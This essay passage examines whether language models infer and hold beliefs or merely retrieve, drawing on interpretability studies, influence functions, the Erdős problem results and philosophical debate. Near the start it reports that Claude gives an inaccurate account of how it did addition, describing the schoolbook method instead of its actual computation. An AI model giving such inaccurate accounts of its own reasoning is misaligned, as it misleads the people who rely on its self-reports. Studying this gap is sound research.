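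When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the graph showed the same features as before, with the estimate and the last digit computed in parallel. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately.

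A chatbot's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence about whether or how it reasoned, even though explaining its steps gives a strong impression of thinking that a page of links does not. But a wrong explanation doesn't show that no reasoning took place. Claude did work out the sum, and people also misdescribe how they reached a conclusion.

Claude also used part of this method on problems that don't look like sums. In one text, it had to predict the year of publication for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the answer changed to 1998. A stored list of sums would be little use for this unless something else detected that the citation needed addition.

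### Checks on other questions and models

These examples were chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, the graphs leave out a lot of what the model does, including how it selects which earlier words to draw on. The results show that Claude sometimes infers, but they can't show how often.

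Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, later wrote 100 sentences like the one about Dallas, half with an American state as the missing step and half with a country. They tested Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, and had another language model sort Gemma's features into groups. The sorting produced a group for the missing state or country in 97 cases. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found suitable features in two.

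Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even on questions the model had initially got wrong. So a model can have the right intermediate step and still not reach the right answer.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a larger study of its newer models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether the models experience anything. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the internal pattern that makes the model more likely, on average across many texts, to use that word at some point. They could then look for words that a model was using in its calculations but not writing.

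The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, the answer changed to fit the new intermediate step in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

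The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the pattern for "ant" already contained some of the pattern for "6" and so changed the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate steps took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8". Where swaps failed, the model may have reached the answer by another route, such as a memorised shortcut, or the method may have captured the intermediate step badly.

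With longer sums, the steps can appear in sequence. When the researchers gave Opus 4.5 "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" to complete, they saw 21 become prominent first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. The steps of a factual question may not appear in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that models work through them one after another in successive layers.

### Which documents an answer depends on

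Tracing a calculation doesn't show where a model learned to do it. A model that appears to infer may have seen thousands of nearly identical problems. Influence functions help by estimating how an answer would change if a particular document had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without the document and comparing the two versions would give the exact effect, but this would be far too expensive for millions of documents.

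Suppose, for example, that a program predicts the price of a house by averaging 100 past sales. The average is £200,000, and one of the houses sold for £300,000. Removing that sale and recalculating the average would lower the prediction by about £1,010. An influence function estimates this change without the recalculation. The sale is £100,000 above the average and makes up a hundredth of the data, so the estimated fall is £1,000.

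For a language model with weights θ, the influence of a document x on some measure f of the answer is:

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here L is the model's prediction error on the document, and ∇L shows how that error changes with the weights, which determines how training on the document adjusts them. H describes how strongly the training data as a whole holds the weights in place, and ∇f shows how the answer changes with the weights. With billions of weights, H is too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

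Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to test whether models retrieve their answers to reasoning questions. They studied two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million documents from the models' training data by influence for 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions from three kinds of simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

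| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the 500 most influential documents | for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger | almost never |
| Same documents influence different questions | mostly not | usually, if the questions are of the same kind |
| Influence of a single document | usually stronger | usually weaker |

The models rarely relied on documents containing the answer to a reasoning question, even when the 5 million included such documents. For slope questions, the most influential documents often contained a formula or computer code for calculating the slope between any pair of points. Ruis and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is unlike retrieval, and that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them.

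The evidence supports this for the questions tested, but all of them were simple mathematics, and the researchers had picked kinds of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, so the most influential document for a question might have been missing. To check the influence scores, the researchers removed highly ranked documents from a smaller set used for further training, then repeated that training. The model's accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random, so the scores do reflect some real influence.

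A later experiment gives a less favourable picture of how well models combine facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had read. The training text described 100,000 invented people, including each person's birthday and closest friend. A model might learn that Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry and when Thierry was born. The researchers then asked the model when Zinedine's closest friend was born, and it had to answer without writing out any steps.

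The models answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only 1% or 2% of two-step questions, which combined two facts. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people greatly improved the two-step answers about those people, to 76% correct in the best version. That figure covers only people whose questions the model had not practised in the final stage of training. The same model still answered only 1% or 2% correctly for people who had appeared only in separate biographies. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people instead of a general way of combining facts.

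This weakens the Dallas example as evidence of inference. Dallas, Austin and Texas appear together in a huge number of documents, and Claude may be able to take the two steps only because those documents already connected them. The swap with California still shows that Claude took two steps, but it doesn't show that Claude could combine any two facts it knows.

The models in this experiment had at most 774 million weights, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, and learned only from invented biographies. Karmim and colleagues argue that making the models larger would not help, and cite studies that found similar failures in versions of Claude and Gemini. But they note that the problem largely disappears when both facts are in the prompt or the model can write down the intermediate step. Reasoning models routinely write such steps, and a chatbot with search adds the facts it finds to the prompt.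 The weakness therefore matters most when a chatbot has to answer immediately from its weights.

### Ten problems that GPT-5 did not solve

Another way to test for inference is to ask a question that nobody has answered, because a system can't retrieve a solution that no document contains. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 briefly seemed to have passed this test ten times.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. The mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems listed as open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously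 unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom explaining that "open" on the website means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Weil deleted the post.

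Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. That seems unfair, because by Bloom's account the model had found references, and it was Weil, an OpenAI executive, who described them as new solutions. Finding them was useful, since Bloom had compiled the list and didn't know about these papers. But people expect this kind of success from a very good search engine, and Weil mistook it for discovery.

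People can make this mistake even when they are trying to avoid it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price started giving batches of Erdős problems to chatbots in December 2025. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced that a language model had solved Problem 333 on its own and that, to the best of their knowledge, no human had solved it before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

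The model may have found its own proof for Problem 333, even though one had already been published. But when a published solution exists, the answer alone can't rule out that the model learned the proof from it.

### Solutions that nobody had found

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto used another AI system, Aristotle, to check the proof's logic. The two had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were.

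That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported a search through 700 problems listed as open. Its system settled 13 of them, four with new solutions and nine by finding existing ones. Unlike Weil, the team counted the two kinds of result separately.

A much more important result followed on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that as more points are placed in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and mathematicians generally agreed. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

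Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a top mathematics journal without hesitation. People improved on the result within weeks, and others used related techniques to make progress on different problems.

Retrieval is a poor explanation for this counterexample, because no solution had been published and a system that repeated what mathematicians had written would have been more likely to defend the conjecture. The model drew on existing ideas, as mathematicians do, but it had to work out how to apply them to a problem that nobody had solved with them.

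OpenAI has disclosed little about how its models got such results, including how many attempts they needed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more transparent test. Epoch, a research institute, asked Bloom to choose his favourite unsolved problems, and he picked 68 that he considered important and difficult. As of August 2026, nobody knew a solution to any of them. A model had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. For each problem, it had 72 hours and $300 of computing. It had no internet access but could consult a collection of mathematics papers.

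Epoch tested five models, and only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. With larger budgets and repeated attempts outside the official run, it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Solved in the official run | Successful attempts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | no | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | disproved | yes | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | yes | 4 of 4 |
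| 548 | proved | no | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | no | 1 of 3 |

All 172 attempts at the other 63 problems failed. No mathematician had solved any of these problems either, so a score of 3% is not evidence that Astra can hardly reason. The test also requires a lot of extra work. The proof about points in a plane took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a result that the paper could cite.

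Lean checks the logic, so judging the solutions correct doesn't depend on an expert being impressed by fluent writing. Lean can't check whether somebody had already published a solution, as Erdős had for Problem 333. But Bloom chose well-known, difficult problems, so it would be surprising if he and everyone else had overlooked earlier solutions to all five.

Success on these problems may not carry over to other subjects, or even to the rest of mathematics. Bloom told Physics World that AI seems much better at some kinds of mathematics than others, and that, as far as he knows, it has done nothing interesting in category theory, a highly abstract branch.

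### Approximate retrieval

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has argued that what looks like reasoning in a language model is "approximate retrieval". A database returns exactly what was stored in it, whereas a language model produces text that resembles its training data but may not match any particular document. If the training data contains many worked solutions, the model can produce text that resembles one without reasoning.

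His group tested this in 2023 with puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of them. When the group gave the blocks and moves unfamiliar names but kept the logic the same, GPT-4 solved almost none. A system that had worked out how the moves affect the blocks should have done better with the new names.

Other researchers found similar weaknesses. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 decoded messages much better when each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, a common choice online, than when it had moved by a less common number. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that models' scores fell. Some models also used irrelevant details in their calculations. Told that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average, they might subtract five from the total. Ruis and colleagues note that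 such studies generally found that models reason better about problems common in their training data.

One reply is that people also fail at problems they could solve in another form. In one puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers, but many get it right when a rule with the same logic is about under-age drinking. We don't conclude that the people who fail the first version only retrieve their answers. Still, few adults who can solve a school problem about kiwis would subtract the small ones, so some of the models' failures showed that they were relying on superficial patterns.

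Newer models do better. In 2024 Kambhampati's group reported that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved nearly all of the ordinary block puzzles and about half of the disguised ones. But models can still be brittle. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that models can have the facts they need for a task and still rely on superficial cues.

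A defender of approximate retrieval can also explain the new proofs. Kambhampati has proposed combining language models with programs that check their output. On this view, the model suggests many solutions that resemble ones it has seen, and a checker rejects the bad ones. The checker supplies the logic, so the two together can solve a new problem even if the model can't reason.

Checking probably matters. Price had one copy of a chatbot look for errors in another's proof, and repeated this until he had something that seemed to work. But a checker is only useful if some of the suggestions are right, and there are far too many possible proofs for a model to find a long one by luck. To make good enough suggestions for an unsolved problem, the model has to choose ideas that fit the problem and combine them, which is much of what a mathematician does before checking a proof.

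The objection also depends on how broadly one defines "retrieval". If it means finding an answer similar to a stored one, it doesn't describe the traced calculations, the influence of worked procedures or the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture very well. If it also covers recalling a method and applying it to a new case, it describes all of these, but it also describes a pupil who remembers how to calculate a slope. Approximate retrieval in this broader sense is a kind of inference, so it is not an objection to saying that language models infer.

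### A difference of degree

Wang and colleagues distinguish retrieval from reasoning by how much a system has to transform information to reach an answer. Recalling that Austin is the capital of Texas takes almost no transformation, completing the sentence about Dallas takes a little, and finding a counterexample to an old conjecture takes a great deal. They treat retrieval and reasoning as ends of a continuum because most tasks need both.

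On this definition, search engines and language models differ in degree. When Google began using a neural network to work out which way a Brazilian traveller was going, its search engine was doing a small amount of inference to choose a page. Claude did somewhat more when it inferred Austin from Dallas. GPT-6 Astra can combine far more steps than Google's 2019 search engine could, far more reliably and across far more subjects.

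A search engine that only lists existing pages can't return a proof that nobody has written, however good its ranking is, whereas a system that writes its own text can. This limit on the search engine's output no longer applies once the engine adds a language model that writes answers, as Google's now does.

Philip L's second reason is therefore a good one for judging a modern language model more intelligent than a traditional search engine, but not when the judgment rests on an ordinary answer. Both systems can answer "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" by recall, and a user who asks only questions like that will hardly ever see the chatbot do anything else.

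## Library or librarian: whether a model's words are its own

Even a chatbot that draws inferences may have no opinions of its own. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that language models are cultural technologies, tools that, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have already thought. If she is right, "ChatGPT believes that…" makes no more sense than "the library believes that…", and chatbots belong in the same category as search engines.

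### Chatbots as libraries

Gopnik and three colleagues set out the view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., 2025), published in *Science*. They compare language models to writing, print, library catalogues, internet search and Wikipedia, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. Models also rearrange this information, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language, which makes them similar to markets. The price of wheat sums up what thousands of farmers and bakers know. It leaves out nearly all the detail, but buyers can still use it, and nobody thinks the price has beliefs. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model learned from.

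Farrell and colleagues also argue that language models, unlike people and other animals, don't perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, or set themselves new goals. They write that a model only samples text, and that it makes things up because it has no conception of truth and falsity. They think people see agents in such systems because large, impersonal systems are hard to think about, and because people have always used characters in stories to pass on information. They describe chatbots as successors to characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

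The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had made a similar comparison between ChatGPT and Google in his February 2023 New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, quoted in part in blog posts by Althouse (2023) and Jerz (2023). Its subheading contrasts the chatbot's paraphrases with Google's quotes. Chiang describes Xerox photocopiers that compressed images to save space and so printed copies with readable but wrong numbers. He argues that ChatGPT likewise keeps much of the web's information but loses the exact words, and that readers don't notice the loss because the chatbot fills the gaps with fluent sentences.

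Shalizi, the statistician among Gopnik's co-authors, puts the view most bluntly. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025), he calls language models "a new form of information retrieval" and says they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, or even goals in the way a thermostat does. If a user tells a model to be an agent, it produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, which he thinks doesn't make it one.

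In a March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) added that models also synthesise, using learned formulas, such as the standard layout of a scientific paper, to produce text they could never have memorised. He borrowed the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals, and intellect, the intelligence a culture has stored up. Inventing the alphabet took great intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. In his view, a language model gives its users intellect in this sense without being intelligent itself.

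Part of his evidence is that influence functions can trace a model's answer to the documents it depends on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which he wrote with Farrell, makes the same point and calls it a "category error" to treat models as self-motivated agents in the making. But tracing an answer to documents doesn't show that the model merely retrieved it. The documents that Ruis and colleagues traced for questions about slopes often demonstrated the method instead of giving the answer.

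Shalizi's claim that models don't reason is hard to reconcile with the traced answer about Dallas. It became harder to defend ten weeks after his talk, when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture. He could reply that the proof recombined learned formulas, but in that case recombining formulas can produce much of what people call intelligence. His claim about beliefs is more plausible, because a system might work things out without holding any view about them.

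### How a new sentence can have an old meaning

The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald test this part of the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They call their version "bibliotechnism". It holds that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The obvious difficulty is that language models, unlike libraries, write sentences nobody has written before.

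Suppose a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald call the meaning of her words basic, which by their definition only an agent (something with beliefs, desires and intentions) can produce. The same words in a printed copy of her book have derivative meaning. They refer to Shakespeare because a chain of causes connects them to the words she wrote. Even if a page blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the copy is still about Shakespeare.

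To see whether new sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way, Lederman and Mahowald start with much simpler programs. One picks single words at random from its training text and copies them. Each word is like a photocopied word, so "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet. The output is mostly gibberish, but very rarely the program will print a sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think this sentence would mean nothing as a whole, because only luck put the words together. They compare it to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

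A program does a little better if it chooses each word based on the one before. It might write "Shakespeare wrote plays", because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". But its choice of "plays" depends only on "wrote", so it could just as easily write "Plato wrote plays". Lederman and Mahowald doubt that whole sentences made this way mean anything. A program that bases each word on the previous 999 will copy long passages, like a photocopier.

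Their next program replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody had thought it before, but it still means something. The name gets its meaning from earlier uses of "Plato", and the sentence gets its structure from the biographer's original.

Language models have to carry over something more general than the structure of one sentence. Grammar isn't enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility, which means that somebody could understand the sentence by the ordinary conventions of the language. As a rough check, they suggest asking whether a model trained on intelligible text reliably writes intelligible text, and whether one trained on gibberish would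 write gibberish. Both seem true of language models. A new sentence can therefore get the meanings of its words from earlier uses of those words, and the "glue" that joins them from the intelligibility of the training text.

This is a good defence of the library view. It shows that a meaningful sentence need not come from a mind, even if no document contains it. For example, Google's AI Overview made a claim about two German publishers that was in none of the pages it linked to, but every word of the claim could still have had derivative meaning.

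### A name with no source

Lederman and Mahowald then give an example that their own defence can't easily handle. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name without revealing who it was, so that they could guess. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who is evidently Maximilien Robespierre. According to GPT-4, Starlight was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy and played a critical role in the French Revolution. Starlight became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, which ran the Reign of Terror, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction.

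"Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no training text uses the name for him. Lederman and Mahowald make this a condition of success in the task. "Plato" in the altered sentence could inherit its reference from earlier uses of "Plato", but "Marion Starlight" has no earlier uses of the right kind. They call this the novel reference problem. The problem is harder if a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them, because no text could have referred to those parts before the model drew them.

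On a standard theory, associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, people introduce a name by intending to use it for somebody. If GPT-4 has intentions, it can introduce names too. Anyone who denies that it has intentions has to attribute the intention behind a new name to a human, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have suggested that the people who rate a model's answers during feedback training might, through their intentions, connect its words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald object that base models, which haven't had this training, also write text that seems meaningful. They conjecture that base models could also do the naming task well enough.

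The model's creators might supply the intention instead. A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the number still refers to that temperature because the makers intended every reading to work that way. But suppose one team builds a language model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the chatbot's output meant something and identical output from the measuring tool did not.

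The user who wrote the prompt might instead intend the name to refer to whoever the text describes. To counter this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a model that receives randomly generated prompts, one of which matches their own request word for word. They think the "Marion Starlight" in its reply would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything.

Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising candidate for the source of meaning in a model's words. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that text can get its meaning from its interpreters. Under a simple version of this idea, a sentence formed by wind in the sand would have meaning. Cappelen and Dever avoid that result by choosing the interpretation that would give the reader the most knowledge, since random marks in sand give none. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a frog that has evolved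 to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". A listener could learn the next day's weather from it, but the frog isn't speaking English.

The objection about random prompts seems the weakest of these. Lederman and Mahowald themselves hold that a random prompt means nothing, so they are asking us to accept that a meaningless prompt can get a meaningful answer. Someone who doesn't share their intuition about such an unlikely event gives up very little.

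The example is also less impressive because a simpler program could match it. A programmer could store facts about 1,000 historical figures and write a program that picks one, makes up a name and prints the facts under it. If it picked Robespierre, the invented name would refer to him as clearly as GPT-4's did, yet nobody would credit the program with intentions. The programmer's intentions would explain its success, just as the makers' intentions explain the thermometer's. But nobody wrote GPT-4 to do this task, so how it gained the ability is better evidence than the new name.

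It's also unclear when GPT-4 settled on Robespierre. As Shanahan and colleagues pointed out, a chatbot playing twenty questions need not have an object in mind. GPT-4 may likewise have begun with a vaguely revolutionary life and added details until only Robespierre fitted. In that case, it didn't intend to refer to him when it first wrote the name. In a model whose workings they can inspect, researchers could look for an internal pattern for "Robespierre" before the text singles him out, much as Anthropic's researchers found one for "spider" while a model processed a question that didn't mention spiders.

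Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the problem is some evidence that language models have intentions. They have some sympathy with a version of the library view on which most of a model's text is meaningful but the names it invents refer to nobody. The difficulty with that version is that readers can work out who Marion Starlight is, which would be strange if the name referred to no one.

### Beliefs as explanations

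The simplest solution is to accept that the model has intentions, and interpretationism gives a way to do so without supposing anything mysterious. All it asks is whether supposing that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald use three tests of a good explanation:

- **Accuracy.** Its predictions are right often enough.
- **Power.** It makes predictions in many different situations, and people can identify those situations without already knowing what the system will do.
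- **Tractability.** People can work out the predictions easily.

An explanation can do well on one test and fail overall. "The apple falls because it wants to reach the ground" is easy to use, but nobody can tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. Gravity takes more effort to calculate with but predicts far more. For predicting what people do, though, wants and beliefs are more useful than physics. If a woman wants coffee and believes the café sells it, we can predict that she will go there, that she won't want another cup after she has had several, and that she may be back tomorrow. A physicist's account of her atoms would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict where she will be at eleven o'clock.

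People can also be wrong about which explanation is best. Somebody who talked to ELIZA for an hour might explain its replies by attributing beliefs to it, but its stored keywords and templates explain them better, because they predict the absurd replies as well as the sensible ones.

Having beliefs in this sense doesn't require consciousness, any particular internal structure or much intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, on many philosophical views, rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs.

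"Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" suggests there is a reasonable case that language models have beliefs, on the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them helps explain and predict its behavior. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a description of Lu. The model might reply that Lu is a human who does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation of the reply would involve billions of weights, and nobody could use it to guess what the model will say. If we assume the model believes that Lu is a professor of French history, we can immediately predict most of the reply. Attributing beliefs can help even when the model makes something up. If it says, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

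### The three tests on Google Search and a chatbot

Lederman and Mahowald don't apply the tests to search engines, but doing so is easy. Suppose somebody says that a version of Google Search that only lists pages believes George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*. This correctly predicts the results for "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", but it also suggests that Google would resist a query such as "why Dickens wrote *Middlemarch*", as a person with that belief would. The engine instead looks for pages that match the query, whether or not they correct the mistake. The description "It lists relevant pages that other pages link to" predicts both results and is just as easy to use.

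A chatbot that believes George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* should correct a user who credits Dickens, say that a woman wrote the book, leave it out of a list of Dickens's novels, and give the right answer in a literary quiz it writes. Modern chatbots generally do these things. They all work by predicting the next token, but knowing that isn't enough to work out which token will come next.

| Test | "Google Search believes it" | "The chatbot believes it" |
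|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | good for a direct question, poor for misleading queries | mostly good, with some errors |
| Power | little beyond the direct question | covers follow-up questions, corrections, lists and quizzes |
| Tractability | easy, but matching and ranking are as easy to use | easy, while nobody can calculate with the weights by hand |

Interpretationism therefore gives a reason to say that ChatGPT believes things and Google's list of links doesn't, a reason that Searle's Chinese Room argument could not provide. It doesn't depend on the chat window, because it would still apply if someone asked the same questions by post and read the replies on paper. By the same tests, Google's AI Mode should do about as well as ChatGPT.

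The comparison with weights may make the chatbot's case look stronger than it is, because people can also explain its answers in other ways. "It writes what a well-informed, helpful person would write" is as easy to use as "it believes that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*". It also explains why the same model will say that Dickens wrote the book if a user asks it to play a confused Victorian. An interpretationist might answer that the beliefs belong to the helpful character, as defenders of Sydney-like characters hold. The tests favour beliefs over calculations with weights, but they do not settle whether the model or the character has those beliefs.

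### When the answers don't fit together

Language models sometimes contradict themselves, or change their answers when a question is reworded. Lederman and Mahowald reply that we still say people have beliefs, even though people shiver and make slips of the tongue, which their beliefs don't explain. Whether such failures count against a model having beliefs depends on how common and serious they are. If a model contradicted itself about Lu in every second reply, saying that it had beliefs about Lu would be useless. If it did so about everything, interpretationists would say it had no beliefs at all.

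By this standard, the experiment with invented biographies is evidence that the models had learned associations rather than beliefs. Someone who believed two facts about a person could nearly always combine them, but Karmim and colleagues' models hardly ever did so unless their training text had already combined facts about that person.

However, those were small models that had to answer immediately. Whether beliefs explain a model's behaviour may depend on the model, and even on whether it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

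### Words without the world

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the more basic objection that a system trained only on the form of language (marks, pixels or sounds) can't learn what the language means. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it, usually about something outside language. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A language model's training text contains only the expressions, so in their view the model has nothing to learn the pairs from.

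They wrote this two years before ChatGPT, and one of their examples of exaggeration is Google's claim that BERT could understand the intent behind a search. If their argument works, it counts against search engines and chatbots equally.

They illustrate the argument with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

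The octopus does well while A chats about her day. Then she invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it has noticed that B often replied to similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself, as ELIZA's users did. Finally, a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't understand her and can't help. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the bear question, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

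Today's chatbots answer such requests much better, but this doesn't refute Bender and Koller, since a model can learn what people say about bears from text. The octopus had only two people's messages, while a modern model learns from trillions of tokens, including many descriptions of ropes, bears and coconuts. This makes their argument harder to test, because when people have described so much of the world, it is hard to find a question that only somebody with experience of it could answer.

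Other philosophers and scientists deny that speakers or writers need direct contact with the things they talk or write about. Nobody alive has met Shakespeare, but people can refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that whether language models can refer to him depends on whether the models belong to that community too. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning consists of the relations between concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text.

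Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict text. Most chatbots have been trained on feedback as well, and many can process images. It's debatable whether a model can learn anything about what speakers intend from people's ratings of answers, but the octopus had no ratings to learn from.

Even if Bender and Koller are right, a chatbot's sentences could still have derivative meaning, just as a photocopier makes meaningful copies without understanding them. Their argument is therefore good support for the library view.

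### Whether the tests are too generous

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Deflating Deflationism* that a loose account of belief, such as Dennett's interpretationism, might count simple chatbots or chess computers as true believers. Block's imaginary lookup table is even more awkward for such an account. We could predict its replies very well by assuming it believes that *Middlemarch* is long, and nobody could predict them by using the table of 10^1500 conversations instead. So the table would pass all three tests, although it only looks up lines that programmers stored.

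An interpretationist can accept this, since having beliefs in this sense doesn't require intelligence. "The chatbot believes it" then becomes a modest claim, and most people who make it probably mean something more. Alternatively, the interpretationist can add a condition about how the system produces its behaviour. That would exclude the table, but it would mean giving up the idea that behaviour alone determines whether a system has beliefs.

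Strict accounts have the opposite problem of ruling out too much. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If an account made this discomfort part of the definition of belief, a creature without such feelings would have no beliefs, however well it kept track of the facts. Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "specificity problem" for the difficulty of choosing how strict an account should be. The problem affects arguments that chatbots lack minds as much as arguments that they have them.

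### What an argument against a chatbot's mind has to show

*Deflating Deflationism* mainly examines two common kinds of argument that try to explain away a chatbot's apparent mind. It has four authors, two of whom work at Google.

The robustness strategy is to look for failures. If a pupil does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the teacher should suspect that the pupil memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that similar failures can count against a language model, but only if nothing else explains them better. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, in which case the mistake is more a problem with its input than with its reasoning.

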